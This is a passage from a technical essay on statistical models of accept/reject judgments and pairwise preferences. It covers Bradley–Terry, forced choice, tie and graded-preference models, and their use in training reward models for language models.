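If exactly one of A and B was accepted, the threshold τ cancels, and the chance that A was the one accepted is σ(u_A − u_B). Rasch used the same cancellation to compare test items. As Hamilton and colleagues recount, Andrich pointed out in 1978 that it turns Rasch's model into Bradley–Terry. In his version, two candidates take the same test, and the result counts only if one passes and the other fails.

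A stricter or more lenient reader gives the same answer, though she may take longer to give it:

| Threshold | Accepts only A | Accepts only B | A's share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24.4% | 11.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% | 15.8% | 69.0% |
| 1.5 | 31.9% | 14.3% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 69.0% |

Because A's share is the same in every row, an analyst can pool such pairs from raters who differ greatly in strictness, provided each rater judged both answers. Pooling acceptance rates instead could reverse the order of A and B.

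Discarding the pairs in which the reader accepts both answers or neither reduces precision only slightly at moderate thresholds. If she judges each answer 100 times at a threshold of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.30 using only the pairs in which she accepts exactly one answer, and 0.29 using the two acceptance rates. At a threshold of 5, however, she accepts exactly one answer in only 3% of pairs.

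#### What the cancellation requires

Both judgments must use the same threshold. If a strict rater with threshold 1.5 judges A and a lenient one with threshold −0.5 judges B, the exponent becomes (1.2 − 1.5) − (0.4 + 0.5) = −1.2, and A's share falls to 23.1%.

For τ to drop out of the ratio, the noise around the threshold must also be logistic, because only the logistic curve has log odds that rise by the same amount for every unit of utility. With normal noise of the same standard deviation, 1.81, A's share is 67.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 76.6% at a threshold of 5, so a demanding reader would appear to see a larger gap between the same two answers.

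Finally, the two judgments must be independent once the threshold is fixed. This condition can fail even when each acceptance rate is exactly logistic. Suppose the reader weighs both answers against the same alternative, such as searching the web herself, and her reactions to all three have independent Gumbel noise. Her acceptance rates are still 66.8% and 47.5%, but both judgments now depend on how attractive the alternative seems at that moment, so they agree more often. She accepts only A 27.0% of the time and only B 7.7% of the time, which raises A's share of these cases to 77.9%.

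A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model does not confirm these premises. Hamilton and colleagues describe a sudden-death contest in which two teams each make an attempt per round until one succeeds and the other fails. Whatever the teams' success probabilities p, their chances of winning follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with strengths p/(1 − p). The same holds when a single fixed threshold leads to one item being accepted and the other rejected, so these split verdicts fit the model under normal, Gumbel or any other noise. Logistic noise is needed for the fitted strengths to stay the same when the threshold moves. An analyst can therefore test for logistic noise by comparing the strengths fitted to strict and lenient raters.

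### Yes–no tasks and forced choice

Psychologists have studied the same relation with faint tones. In the yes–no task described earlier, an observer hears a single burst of static. In the *forced-choice* task, she hears two bursts, one of them with a tone, and says which it was. In signal detection theory, her sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between her average sensations with and without the tone, in standard deviations of the noise.

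Suppose d′ is 1. In the yes–no task, the best criterion lies halfway between the two averages, and she is right Φ(0.5) = 69% of the time. In the forced-choice task, she picks the burst with the stronger sensation. The difference between the two sensations has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so she is right Φ(1/√2) = 76% of the time.

The textbook claim is that forced choice improves sensitivity by a factor of √2. This factor appears when forced choice is treated as a yes–no question about whether the tone was in the first burst. The listener says yes 76% of the time when it was and 24% of the time when it wasn't. On the z scale those rates are 0.71 and −0.71, which are 1.41 apart, compared with 1 in the ordinary yes–no task. Moving the tone from the second burst to the first changes the average difference between the bursts from −1 to +1, which doubles the signal, while the noise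 grows only by a factor of √2.

Experiments have given the prediction little support. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories, then ran their own, comparing forced choice with two successive yes–no judgments at the same timing. They found little evidence that forced choice is free of bias or leaves sensitivity unchanged, and they rejected the √2 gain in their own experiment. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), which also re-analyses published data, reports that accuracy often depends strongly on whether the signal comes first or second.

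A bias towards the first burst is easy to miss in the average percentage correct. If it adds 0.5 to the difference in sensations, the observer with d′ = 1 is right 86% of the time when the tone comes first and 64% when it comes second. The average is 75%, instead of the 76% expected without bias. Averaging the two z values instead of the percentages recovers the 76%, as long as the bias is constant. Researchers can also estimate sensitivity and the observer's decision criterion together, as *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) does for both tasks.

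Judging a chatbot's answers is very different from detecting tones, so we can't infer the factor for raters from these experiments. Still, they give an analyst who combines the two kinds of data reason to estimate how noisy each kind is instead of assuming a factor.

#### Ranking accepted items above rejected ones

Forced choice also gives a way to interpret the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of classifiers. Suppose a classifier trained on accept judgments gives each answer a score. The *ROC curve* plots the share of accepted answers that score above a cut-off against the share of rejected answers that do, for every cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half.

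We can see why by using each rejected answer's score in turn as the cut-off. At each cut-off, the height of the curve is the share of accepted answers that score higher, and the area under the curve is the average of these heights. If three accepted answers score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and three rejected ones score 0.7, −0.4 and −1.5, the accepted answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the area is 0.89. For the observer with d′ = 1, the area is 0.76, the same as her accuracy in forced choice.

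Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the area, so, like comparison data, the area contains no information about where the threshold lies. It also mixes pairs of answers to the same question with pairs of answers to different questions. Suppose people accept 90% of answers to easy questions and 10% of answers to hard ones, and a classifier scores each answer only by how easy its question is. With equally many answers of each kind, the classifier's area is 0.90, although it can't rank two answers to the same question. Developers who want a reward model for ranking answers should compute the area within each prompt.

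Label noise also limits the area. If the reader judges A, B and C equally often, even a classifier given their exact utilities would reach an area of only 0.70.

### Which judgment is noisier

Let s be the standard deviation of a person's reaction to one answer and t that of her threshold. If the reactions and the threshold vary independently, the noise in an accept judgment is √(s² + t²) and the noise in a comparison is s√2, or about 1.41s. When the threshold is steady (t = 0), the accept judgment is less noisy, at s. The two are equally noisy when t = s, and the accept judgment is noisier when t = 2s, at about 2.24s.

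The generous mood that Thurstone described raises the reactions to both specimens, so it cancels in a comparison. It doesn't cancel in an accept judgment, where it has the same effect as a lower threshold. If each reaction has standard deviation s and mood accounts for half the variance, the noise in a comparison is s, rather than the 1.41s it would be if the reactions were independent. The noise in an accept judgment is s in both cases. Contrast between the specimens instead makes comparisons noisier.

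These figures describe single judgments, but estimating a gap in utility from accept judgments requires the reader to judge both answers. Suppose s is 1, the noise is normal, and both answers lie close to the threshold and to each other. The standard error of the gap is 0.18 with 100 comparisons, and the same with 100 accept judgments of each answer if the threshold is steady. The reader reads 200 answers either way, but gives twice as many verdicts with accept judgments. If her threshold also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error from accept judgments rises to 0.25.

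Comparisons should therefore have the largest advantage where standards are vague. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) gives some evidence of this from five experts who judged paintings in three categories, both by comparing pairs and by scoring each painting singly. The experts agreed more when comparing pairs in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for the use of colour, which fits the idea that it grows as the criterion becomes more ambiguous. However, the study had only five experts, and their single judgements were scores instead of yes–no verdicts.

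*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) models thumbs-up ratings and comparisons together. Both depend on the same utilities but have separate noise levels. The noise in a rating includes both the evaluator's error about the item and uncertainty about where the threshold lies. The paper cites a 2020 study by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which found that shared utilities fit human data well, provided the two noise levels can differ.

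Since the scale of utility is arbitrary, Goldberger and Rudi fix it and set the remaining parameters from three quantities a manager could estimate: how often a comparison of two random items is right, how often a rating is right, and what share of items get a thumbs-up. For example, their formula implies that comparisons are right 75% of the time when the noise in a comparison is as large as the typical utility gap. They don't estimate a threshold for each evaluator, so differences in evaluators' strictness count as noise in the ratings.

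### Where each judgment is most informative

An accept judgment gives the most information about an answer's utility when that utility is near the threshold, and a comparison gives the most information about the gap between two answers when their utilities are close. In both cases the person is about equally likely to respond either way, which is when the information in a judgment, p(1 − p), is greatest.

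Thurstone made the same point about win rates when he explained how to weight his equations. A rate of 55% pins down a gap more precisely than a rate of 99% from the same number of judgments, and his formula gives it about nine times the weight. (This concerns the error in units of utility, not the relative error, which is smallest at a win rate of about 92%.)

The best choice of judgment therefore depends on where a pair lies. The following standard errors assume a threshold of 0.5 and logistic noise of equal size in both kinds of judgment:

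| Pair | Utilities | 100 comparisons | 100 accept judgments of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 and 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Two excellent answers | 4.5 and 3.7 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| An excellent and a terrible answer | 3.0 and −2.0 | 1.23 | 0.53 |

The reader accepts both excellent answers more than 95% of the time, so her verdicts hardly distinguish them. It would take nearly 1,800 accept judgments of each to match 100 comparisons. For the last pair, the result of the comparison is nearly certain, and accept judgments measure the gap better. The threshold divides the gap of 5 into two gaps of 2.5, each small enough to measure.

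Goldberger and Rudi use this difference to pick the best few items from a large pool on a limited budget. Their method tends to use ratings early, to find out roughly which items are good, and comparisons later, to order the leading candidates. Early comparisons are often wasted because both items may turn out to be among the worst. In simulations the method did better than the few existing alternatives.

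Comparisons also link items to one another. Suppose P has beaten Q, and R has beaten S. If Q now beats R, the estimate for P rises and the estimate for S falls, although neither took part. From then on, even a rating of Q alone changes the estimates for the other three. Ratings, unlike comparisons, reveal the average utility of the pool, but that average has no bearing on which items are best. A method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will therefore collect too many ratings. Goldberger and Rudi describe making this mistake at first.

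#### The price of unknown thresholds

Without noise, ranking items from accept judgments is very slow. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, assume that all users agree on the order of the items and that each accepts exactly those above her threshold. A user then gives two items different verdicts only if her threshold lies between them. The first user divides the items into two groups, and each later user may divide a group further.

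If a platform doesn't know the thresholds in advance, it needs a number of users proportional to n² to rank n items almost perfectly. Sorting by comparisons takes a number of questions proportional to n log n, because any user can order any pair. For 100 items, that is about 10,000 users versus several hundred comparisons. When scores are random, the smallest gap between neighbouring items is typically around 1/n², and few thresholds fall in a gap that narrow. The expected number of users for a perfect ranking is infinite, even for a handful of items. If the scores were evenly spaced, n log n users would be enough.

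A platform needs more users when their thresholds are poorly matched to the items. If the items all lie in the upper half of the scale while thresholds are spread over the whole of it, the formula of Villemaud and colleagues implies that it needs about twice as many users for the same accuracy. Shan and colleagues similarly found that well-spaced thresholds improve a ranking, but their platform could choose the thresholds, while this one has to discover them.

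The n² figure holds only if reactions are noiseless. With noisy reactions and a fixed threshold, a user would accept the better of two nearby items slightly more often, so repeated judgments could separate them even if the threshold doesn't fall between them. The comparisons in this model are also unrealistically accurate, since people are least reliable on close pairs, which are the pairs that make ranking by thresholds require so many judgments.

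### Turning comparisons into accept labels

A developer may have only comparisons but use software that requires accept/reject labels. The simple solution is to label each winner "accepted" and each loser "rejected", and discard the record of which items were compared with each other. In the earlier data, each item appeared in 200 comparisons. A won 157, B won 108 and C won 35, so their acceptance rates become 78.5%, 54.0% and 17.5%.

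These are still rates of passing a threshold, but a random opponent now sets the threshold. Hamilton and colleagues suggest a similar reading of Rasch's model, in which comparing i with j gives i a test whose difficulty equals j's strength. Without the opponent's identity, the analyst no longer knows how hard the test was.

The new rates preserve the order of the three answers but not the distances between them. In log odds, they put A ahead of B by 1.13 and B ahead of C by 1.71, while the true gaps are 0.8 and 1.2. The gaps are too large because no answer is compared with itself, so A's opponents are weaker on average than B's, and B's are weaker than C's. With a large pool of shared opponents, this advantage would disappear. The gaps would instead be too small, because variation in the opponents' strength would act like noise in the threshold.

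The labels can also put answers in the wrong order when the answers face different opponents. Suppose A meets only an answer with utility 2.2 and C meets only one with utility −1.8. A wins 26.9% of its comparisons and C wins 73.1%. A model trained on the labels alone would learn that people usually reject A and accept C, although A's utility is higher by 2.0. Keeping the pairs together avoids this mistake, because the data would then show only that A is 1 unit worse than its opponent and C is 1 unit better than its own, without determining how A compares with C.

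This could easily happen in chatbot training. If a strong language model writes the candidate answers to some prompts and a weak one writes the answers to others, a good answer to the first kind of prompt is often labelled "rejected" because it was compared with a better one. In effect, each prompt has its own threshold, which depends on the answers the developer happened to sample.

### Pointwise and pairwise losses

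Developers often train on differences between answers even when they have a separate score for each one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when this helps. It reviews earlier studies with mixed results. Training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning in one study and the ranking of speech quality in another, but brought no consistent gain on Atari games.

In their set-up, a developer has several answers to each of many prompts and a noisy numerical reward for each answer. The true reward is the sum of two parts. One depends on the prompt and the answer, and the model can learn it. The other depends only on the prompt and may take any form, so the model may be unable to represent it. Lee and colleagues compare two methods:

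- *Value regression* fits the rewards themselves, by least squares.
- *Value difference regression* fits the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

They judge both by *regret*, the average reward lost by choosing the answers that the fitted model ranks highest.

Reward differences between answers to the same prompt help because the prompt's own contribution cancels. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt have lengths 1 and 2 and rewards 8 and 9, while the answers to a hard prompt have lengths 3 and 4 and rewards 2 and 3. For each prompt, the longer answer's reward is higher by 1. But a straight line fitted to all four points slopes down by 2.2 per unit of length, so a pointwise model that uses only length would score shorter answers higher. A pairwise model recovers the correct slope of +1. The pointwise method has a bias that more data doesn't remove.

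If the model can represent the prompt's contribution, this bias is zero, and which method is better depends on variance. Lee and colleagues give two small examples for linear models, one favouring each method. The first has a single prompt, and the reward is an unknown weight times a feature that is usually 1 and rarely 2. Every answer's reward is informative about the weight, but the difference between two rewards is informative only when the pair contains one answer of each kind. If 1% of answers are of the rare kind, about 2% of pairs are informative.

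The second example has one prompt feature that is almost always 0 and one answer feature that is +1 or −1 equally often. Value regression needs a weight for the rare prompts where the first feature isn't 0, which it can only estimate poorly. Value difference regression doesn't need that weight because it cancels in the difference.

These examples compare upper bounds on the error, and a method's actual error can be lower than its bound. But simulations showed the same pattern. When the prompt contributed nothing of its own, value regression had the lower regret in all eight simulated problems, at every setting where the training data contained some answers of the rarer kind. When those answers made up 2% of the data, value difference regression had the lower regret once the prompt's contribution grew large enough.

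Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on text, using 1,000 prompts with 1,000 answers each from a small Llama model, scored by three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored answers per training prompt, value difference regression had significantly lower regret than the other method under all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few developers collect that many judgments per prompt from people, so the result is most relevant where a program or another model does the scoring.

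All of this concerns numerical rewards and does not apply directly to thumbs-up data. Subtracting one numerical reward from another removes only the level they share, but subtracting one yes–no label from another gives zero whenever the labels match, which also removes any difference in quality that the labels were too coarse to show. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry model with its logistic loss. In one further experiment on mathematical reasoning, which their theory does not cover, training on binary preferences gave more accurate final answers than fitting the numerical rewards.

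#### When one kind of label is useless

In *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) show that neither yes–no labels nor pairwise preferences are always more informative. In their setting, a statistician sees random samples from a distribution with an unknown parameter. Each sample carries a label, "good" if its probability density is above a fixed level and "bad" otherwise. A preference between two samples favours the one with the higher density.

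Without labels, the error in the parameter normally shrinks like 1/√n for n samples. Noiseless labels can speed this up to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 samples, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the good samples are those within some distance c of the mean, so each good sample proves that the mean lies within c of it. The samples nearest the boundary give the tightest limits, and their distance from the boundary shrinks like 1/n.

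Preferences are more informative than accept labels when every sample falls on the same side of the threshold. If the required density is higher than the peak of the normal curve, every sample is bad and the labels add nothing. Preferences still help, because if a sample at 0.2 is preferred to one at 0.6, the mean must lie below their midpoint, 0.4. Many such midpoints narrow down the mean at the fast rate. Labels also add nothing when the threshold is so low that every sample is good, as in an example with a normal distribution cut off at −1 and 1. Accept judgments of two excellent answers have a milder form of this problem.

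For an exponential distribution, labels instead have the advantage over preferences. The density always decreases, so the smaller sample is always preferred whatever the parameter is, and preferences give no information about it. But the point where the density drops below the required level depends on the parameter, and labels locate that point at the fast rate.

Jourdan and Flammarion also consider a statistician who has labels but doesn't know the threshold. She can pair every good sample with every bad one and treat each pair as a preference, which cancels the threshold, as in Andrich's argument. This keeps the fast rate for the normal distribution, but for the exponential the pairs are useless, because the threshold was the only useful part of the label. The number of pairs also overstates the amount of data, since 60 good samples and 40 bad ones make 2,400 pairs from only 100 labels.

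The fast rates require noiseless labels. If each label follows a logistic probability, as in the accept model, the standard estimators converge only at the 1/√n rate.

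## Ties and graded judgments

People who compare two answers may want to say that neither is better, or that one is much better than the other. Adding thresholds on both sides of zero allows both responses, which a single threshold at zero does not.

### Ties

Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that judges sometimes can't perceive a small difference and so declare a tie. In their model a rater picks i when (u_i − u_j) + ε is above η, picks j when it is below −η, and otherwise calls a tie. The number η is half the width of a band around zero. With logistic noise, i wins with probability

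σ(u_i − u_j − η),

as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write it. If η is 0.5, A, whose utility is 0.8 higher than B's, wins 57.4% of the time and B wins 21.4%. The other 21.1% are ties.

Davidson (1970) objected that this breaks Luce's choice axiom. Under the axiom, A should win 2.23 times as often as B, but here it wins 2.68 times as often. Davidson kept the ratio at 2.23 and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. A win for i, a win for j and a tie then have probabilities proportional to π_i, π_j and 2ν√(π_i π_j), where ν controls how common ties are.

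If we set ν to 0.324, both models predict the same share of ties between equally good answers, but they diverge as the gap grows:

| Utility gap | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 0.8 | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| 2.0 | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| 6.0 | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Analysts who want to keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry model usually drop ties or count them as half a win for each side. The right treatment depends on why raters call ties. Dropping them recovers the true gap of 0.8 if raters follow Davidson's model, but gives 0.99 if they follow Rao and Kupper's. Counting half-wins gives 0.60 under Davidson's model and 0.75 under Rao and Kupper's.

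*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fits several of these models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The Rao–Kupper model with a single η predicts wins reasonably well and ties less well. A version that models ties more flexibly fits both wins and ties closely, though its extra parameters would improve the fit in any case. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains language models to argue about moral questions. It estimates Rao–Kupper strengths from a tournament between arguments and uses them, minus a deduction for length, as the training reward.

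Ties can also harm training if developers record them as wins. Chen and colleagues worked with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the model's translations worse. Labelling these pairs as ties and using either tie model removed this harm and kept the trained model closer to the original.

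The tie models avoid the harm because a tie pulls the estimated gap towards zero. At a gap of 0.8 with η = 0.5, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is 0.43 for a win by A and −0.36 for a tie. However, the ties in this experiment came from an automatic score, not human labels. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but leaves preference data with human-labelled ties to future work.

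### Differences too small to notice

Without noise, the band can make a rater's indifference intransitive. Suppose an answer D has a utility of 0.8, halfway between A and B. A rater who can't detect differences below 0.5 finds D as good as both A and B, yet prefers A to B. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) gave axioms for preferences of this kind and showed that they are substantially equivalent to a utility scale with *just noticeable differences*.

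Such a preference relation is a *semiorder*. Nothing is preferred to itself, and two further conditions hold:

- If x is preferred to w, and y to z, then x is preferred to z or y is preferred to w.
- If x is preferred to y, and y to z, then any other option w is either worse than x or better than z.

With a fixed band, both conditions follow from adding up gaps. In the second, for example, x and z are more than twice the band's half-width apart, so w can't be within one half-width of both.

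Because judgments are noisy, many of them together can reveal a difference smaller than the threshold η. With logistic noise, η = 0.5 and a gap of 0.4 between A and D, A beats D 47.5% of the time and loses 28.9% of the time.

In *Threshold Luce Rules*, Horan (2018) combines semiorders with Luce's later choice rule. He argues that the semiorder theory doesn't specify how a person chooses between options she can't tell apart, and that the choice rule gives even a terrible option some chance of being chosen. In his model, a person first discards every option that is clearly worse than another on the menu, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their strengths.

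Suppose "clearly worse" means more than 1.5 units worse. When the menu contains A, B and C, C is eliminated because it is 2.0 below A, and A is chosen 69% of the time. When only B and C are available, C is not eliminated and is chosen 23% of the time. Although A always beats C, the analyst can still work out how far apart they are because B links them. Horan shows that relative utilities are not identified between groups of options with no such link. The same problem arises with undefeated options in the Bradley–Terry model.

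The threshold may also depend on how many options there are. *Monotone threshold representations* (Frick, 2016) models a person who finds an option acceptable if its utility is within δ of the best on the menu, where δ can grow but never shrink as options are added. The model is motivated by evidence that people faced with long menus switch to simpler rules and choose less accurately.

For instance, let δ be 0.5 for two answers and 1.0 for three. Offered A and B, a rater accepts only A, because B is 0.8 worse. If we add C, she accepts both A and B. The longer list has in effect lowered her accept threshold τ from 0.7 to 0.2, even though C is a bad answer.

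An analyst can test this without knowing δ. If a rater accepts x and rejects y from the same menu, x must be better than y. If adding x makes a previously acceptable option unacceptable, x must be better than everything already on the menu, because a longer menu can only make the rater more tolerant. Frick proves that the rater's choices fit the model exactly when these inferences never form a cycle. The result assumes noiseless judgments, so a single mistaken judgment could refute the model.

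### Grades of preference

Now suppose raters can also say whether an answer is slightly or much better. Put thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. A rater calls A "much better" when the noisy difference is above 2, "slightly better" when it is between 0.5 and 2, and so on down to "much worse". If d is the utility gap, the noisy difference passes a threshold τ_k with probability σ(d − τ_k). The probability that it falls between two neighbouring thresholds is therefore

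σ(d − τ_k) − σ(d − τ_{k+1}).

This is the *ordered logit* model. It gives these probabilities:

| Judgment | A against B (gap 0.8) | A against C (gap 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| A slightly better | 34.3% | 31.8% |
| Tie | 21.1% | 10.7% |
| A slightly worse | 15.7% | 5.8% |
| A much worse | 5.7% | 1.8% |

*Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extends the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons whose answers express strength of preference, with ties as a special case. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, derives the ordered logit from ordered cutpoints and notes that it becomes the Bradley–Terry model when there are two possible answers and the Rao–Kupper model when there are three.

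If the ordered logit is correct and the analyst knows the thresholds, one judgment on this five-point scale carries about as much information about the gap as 1.5 forced choices when the gap is 0.8, and as 2.7 when it is 2.0. The advantage is larger at 2.0 because a forced choice there nearly always has the same result, while the grade still varies. At a gap of 0.8, more grades would add little, because five already capture 93% of the information in the noisy difference.

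### Margins set by hand

Developers of reward models first used strength of preference in a simpler way. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, raters chose the better of two responses and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The developers trained the reward model with the loss

−log σ(r_c − r_r − m),

where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and m is a margin that is larger for stronger preferences. One set of margins they tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0. They found that margins could improve accuracy on helpfulness, especially for pairs that differed clearly.

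The expression σ(r_c − r_r − m) is the Rao–Kupper probability of a win, with m in place of η. For the strongest grade, it is also the ordered logit probability, with m as the highest threshold. But it is wrong for weaker grades, because it keeps rising as the gap grows. In the example above, "slightly better" is most probable at a gap of 1.25, midway between its two thresholds, so under the ordered logit this label lowers an estimated gap of 4, whereas the margin loss keeps increasing that gap.

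Margins also increase the estimated gaps between rewards. If A beats B in seven comparisons out of ten, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap between them is 0.85. With a margin of 1 on every comparison, the same choices give an estimate of 1.43.

Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta still filtered out pairs of similar responses, which would include many ties. Lambert says that the usual practice is to record only which response was chosen, and that no method of using the strength of preference has become standard.

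### Thresholds learned from data

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed margins aren't based on a model of how people choose a grade and need new values whenever the scale changes. They instead apply ordered regression to reward models, learning the thresholds together with the rewards, and present this as the first principled framework for graded preferences in reward modelling. The statistical model is essentially Agresti's, but using it to train neural reward models is new.

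They try two losses. The *negative log-likelihood* is minus the logarithm of the ordered logit probability of the grade the rater gave. The *all-threshold loss* treats each threshold as a separate yes–no question about whether the difference lies above it, and adds up a logistic penalty for each question. With the four thresholds used earlier, "slightly better" means yes, yes, yes and no. This loss doesn't correspond to a probability model of the rater, because the answers can't be independent. Any difference above 2 is also above 0.5.

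Neither loss has a finite best solution if the rewards and thresholds fit every training label, as also happens with undefeated options. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squared thresholds to prevent this.

They also compare symmetric thresholds, such as −2 and 2, with thresholds that can differ between the two directions. Symmetry halves the number of thresholds to estimate, and they prove that it must hold under the ordered logit if raters grade both directions alike. Asymmetric thresholds could represent raters who call the first response "much better" more readily than they do the second.

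The experiments trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with seven-level preferences. RewardBench and RM-Bench, the two tests, measure how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Averaging the published scores over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
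| Loss multiplied by strength of preference | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Each grade treated as a fixed probability | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, likelihood, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, likelihood, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Learned thresholds, all-threshold loss, asymmetric | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The symmetric likelihood method has the highest average score and the highest score in seven of the twelve individual comparisons. It leads the strongest older method by 1.7 percentage points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. Learning the thresholds does not guarantee an improvement, since the asymmetric versions do no better than fixed margins. The all-threshold loss slightly outperforms the likelihood when both use asymmetric thresholds, so the asymmetry may explain why it scores lower than the symmetric method.

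These comparisons leave out the plain Bradley–Terry loss. In one set-up where Afsharrad and colleagues did include it, the symmetric method made 282 errors on RewardBench and plain Bradley–Terry made 433. They also report that the average size of an error (the score gap in the wrong direction) fell by 87%. This figure is hard to interpret because the unit of reward is arbitrary. Dividing every score by ten would shrink the errors by 90% without correcting any of them, and the penalty on thresholds favours a smaller scale.

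Results on 448 held-out comparisons are better evidence that the method learns the grades. The method predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of them and came within one level for 72.5%. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead fitted thresholds to reward models already trained by the older methods, the best results were 16.1% for the exact grade and 48.7% for within one level.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) grades single responses instead of differences between responses. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale, and the probability that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. Suppose the ratings 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for one response, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for another. The first response gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the two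 ratings are equal with probability 0.33.

Each response therefore has its own spread, as in Thurstone's full law. The distribution can even have two peaks, if some people love an answer and others hate it. But training on comparisons alone doesn't give the ratings a fixed meaning, because it moves chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, even when both are good. The method can therefore add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", which confine a response to part of the scale and can give its rating an absolute meaning. These labels hardly affect ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks went from 74.2% to 73.9%.

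### When the strength of a preference is uninformative

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that discarding grades can improve a ranking. In their model raters give a score k from −K to K, without zero, and the probability of k is proportional to

exp(φ(d) + ψ(k)) if k is positive, and exp(−φ(d) + ψ(k)) if k is negative.

The function φ increases with the utility gap d, and ψ(k), which is the same for k and −k, determines how common each strength is. To find the probability of a strength k given that the first item wins, we divide by the total for all positive scores. The factor exp(φ(d)) cancels and leaves

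exp(ψ(k)) / Σ exp(ψ(j)), with the sum taken over j from 1 to K.

This doesn't contain d, so once we know which item won, we learn nothing more about the gap from the strength of the preference. If a rater picks the same winner in both cases, she is as likely to say "much better" about two nearly equal answers as about an excellent and a terrible one.

Xu and colleagues analyse a ranking method that adds up the scores. Under this assumption, the strengths only add noise to the total. Suppose A beats B 69% of the time, and the winner gets 1 or 3 points with equal probability. Ranking the two by points then takes about 29% more comparisons than ranking them by wins to reach the same reliability. Xu and colleagues prove that the ratio of the error rate from points to the error rate from wins grows without limit as the number of comparisons increases.

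The loss comes from adding up the scores as if they measured distance. Fitting the same model by maximum likelihood would give identical utilities with and without the grades, because the part of the likelihood that involves strength doesn't depend on d. Under the ordered logit, however, the grades do carry information, since the rater says "much better" 40% of the time when A beats B and 61% of the time when A beats C.

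The assumption is plausible if grades mainly reflect how people talk, with some raters calling every preference strong. It could also hold if raters grade how much they care about a topic. It is less plausible for sports scores, which Xu and colleagues also consider, since a much stronger team should win by more. They show that extreme outcomes are rarer in basketball, film ratings and AI-generated ratings of chatbot answers, but this only describes how often each strength occurs overall and doesn't test whether strength depends on the gap.

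Meta's chatbot data contradict the assumption that the strength of a preference is unrelated to the gap. If it were unrelated, a reward model would predict strong and weak preferences equally well. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, *Llama 2* reports reward-model accuracy of 80.7% for "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better".

An older dataset looks more like Xu's model. Agresti reprints the judgments of 30 secretaries who compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale. Across all ten pairs, 79% of mild preferences, 72% of moderate ones and 76% of strong ones favoured the ribbon with the higher estimated merit. The fitted ordered logit predicts about 60% for mild preferences and 82% for strong ones. But Agresti found that the ordered logit fits adequately overall. The sample is also too small to show which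 model is right, especially because each secretary judged every pair.

#### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

It is hard to judge from separate datasets whether developers should collect ratings or graded preferences, because the prompts and responses differ too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same pairs of responses. Raters first scored each response on five-point scales, including one for helpfulness, and then said which was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid.

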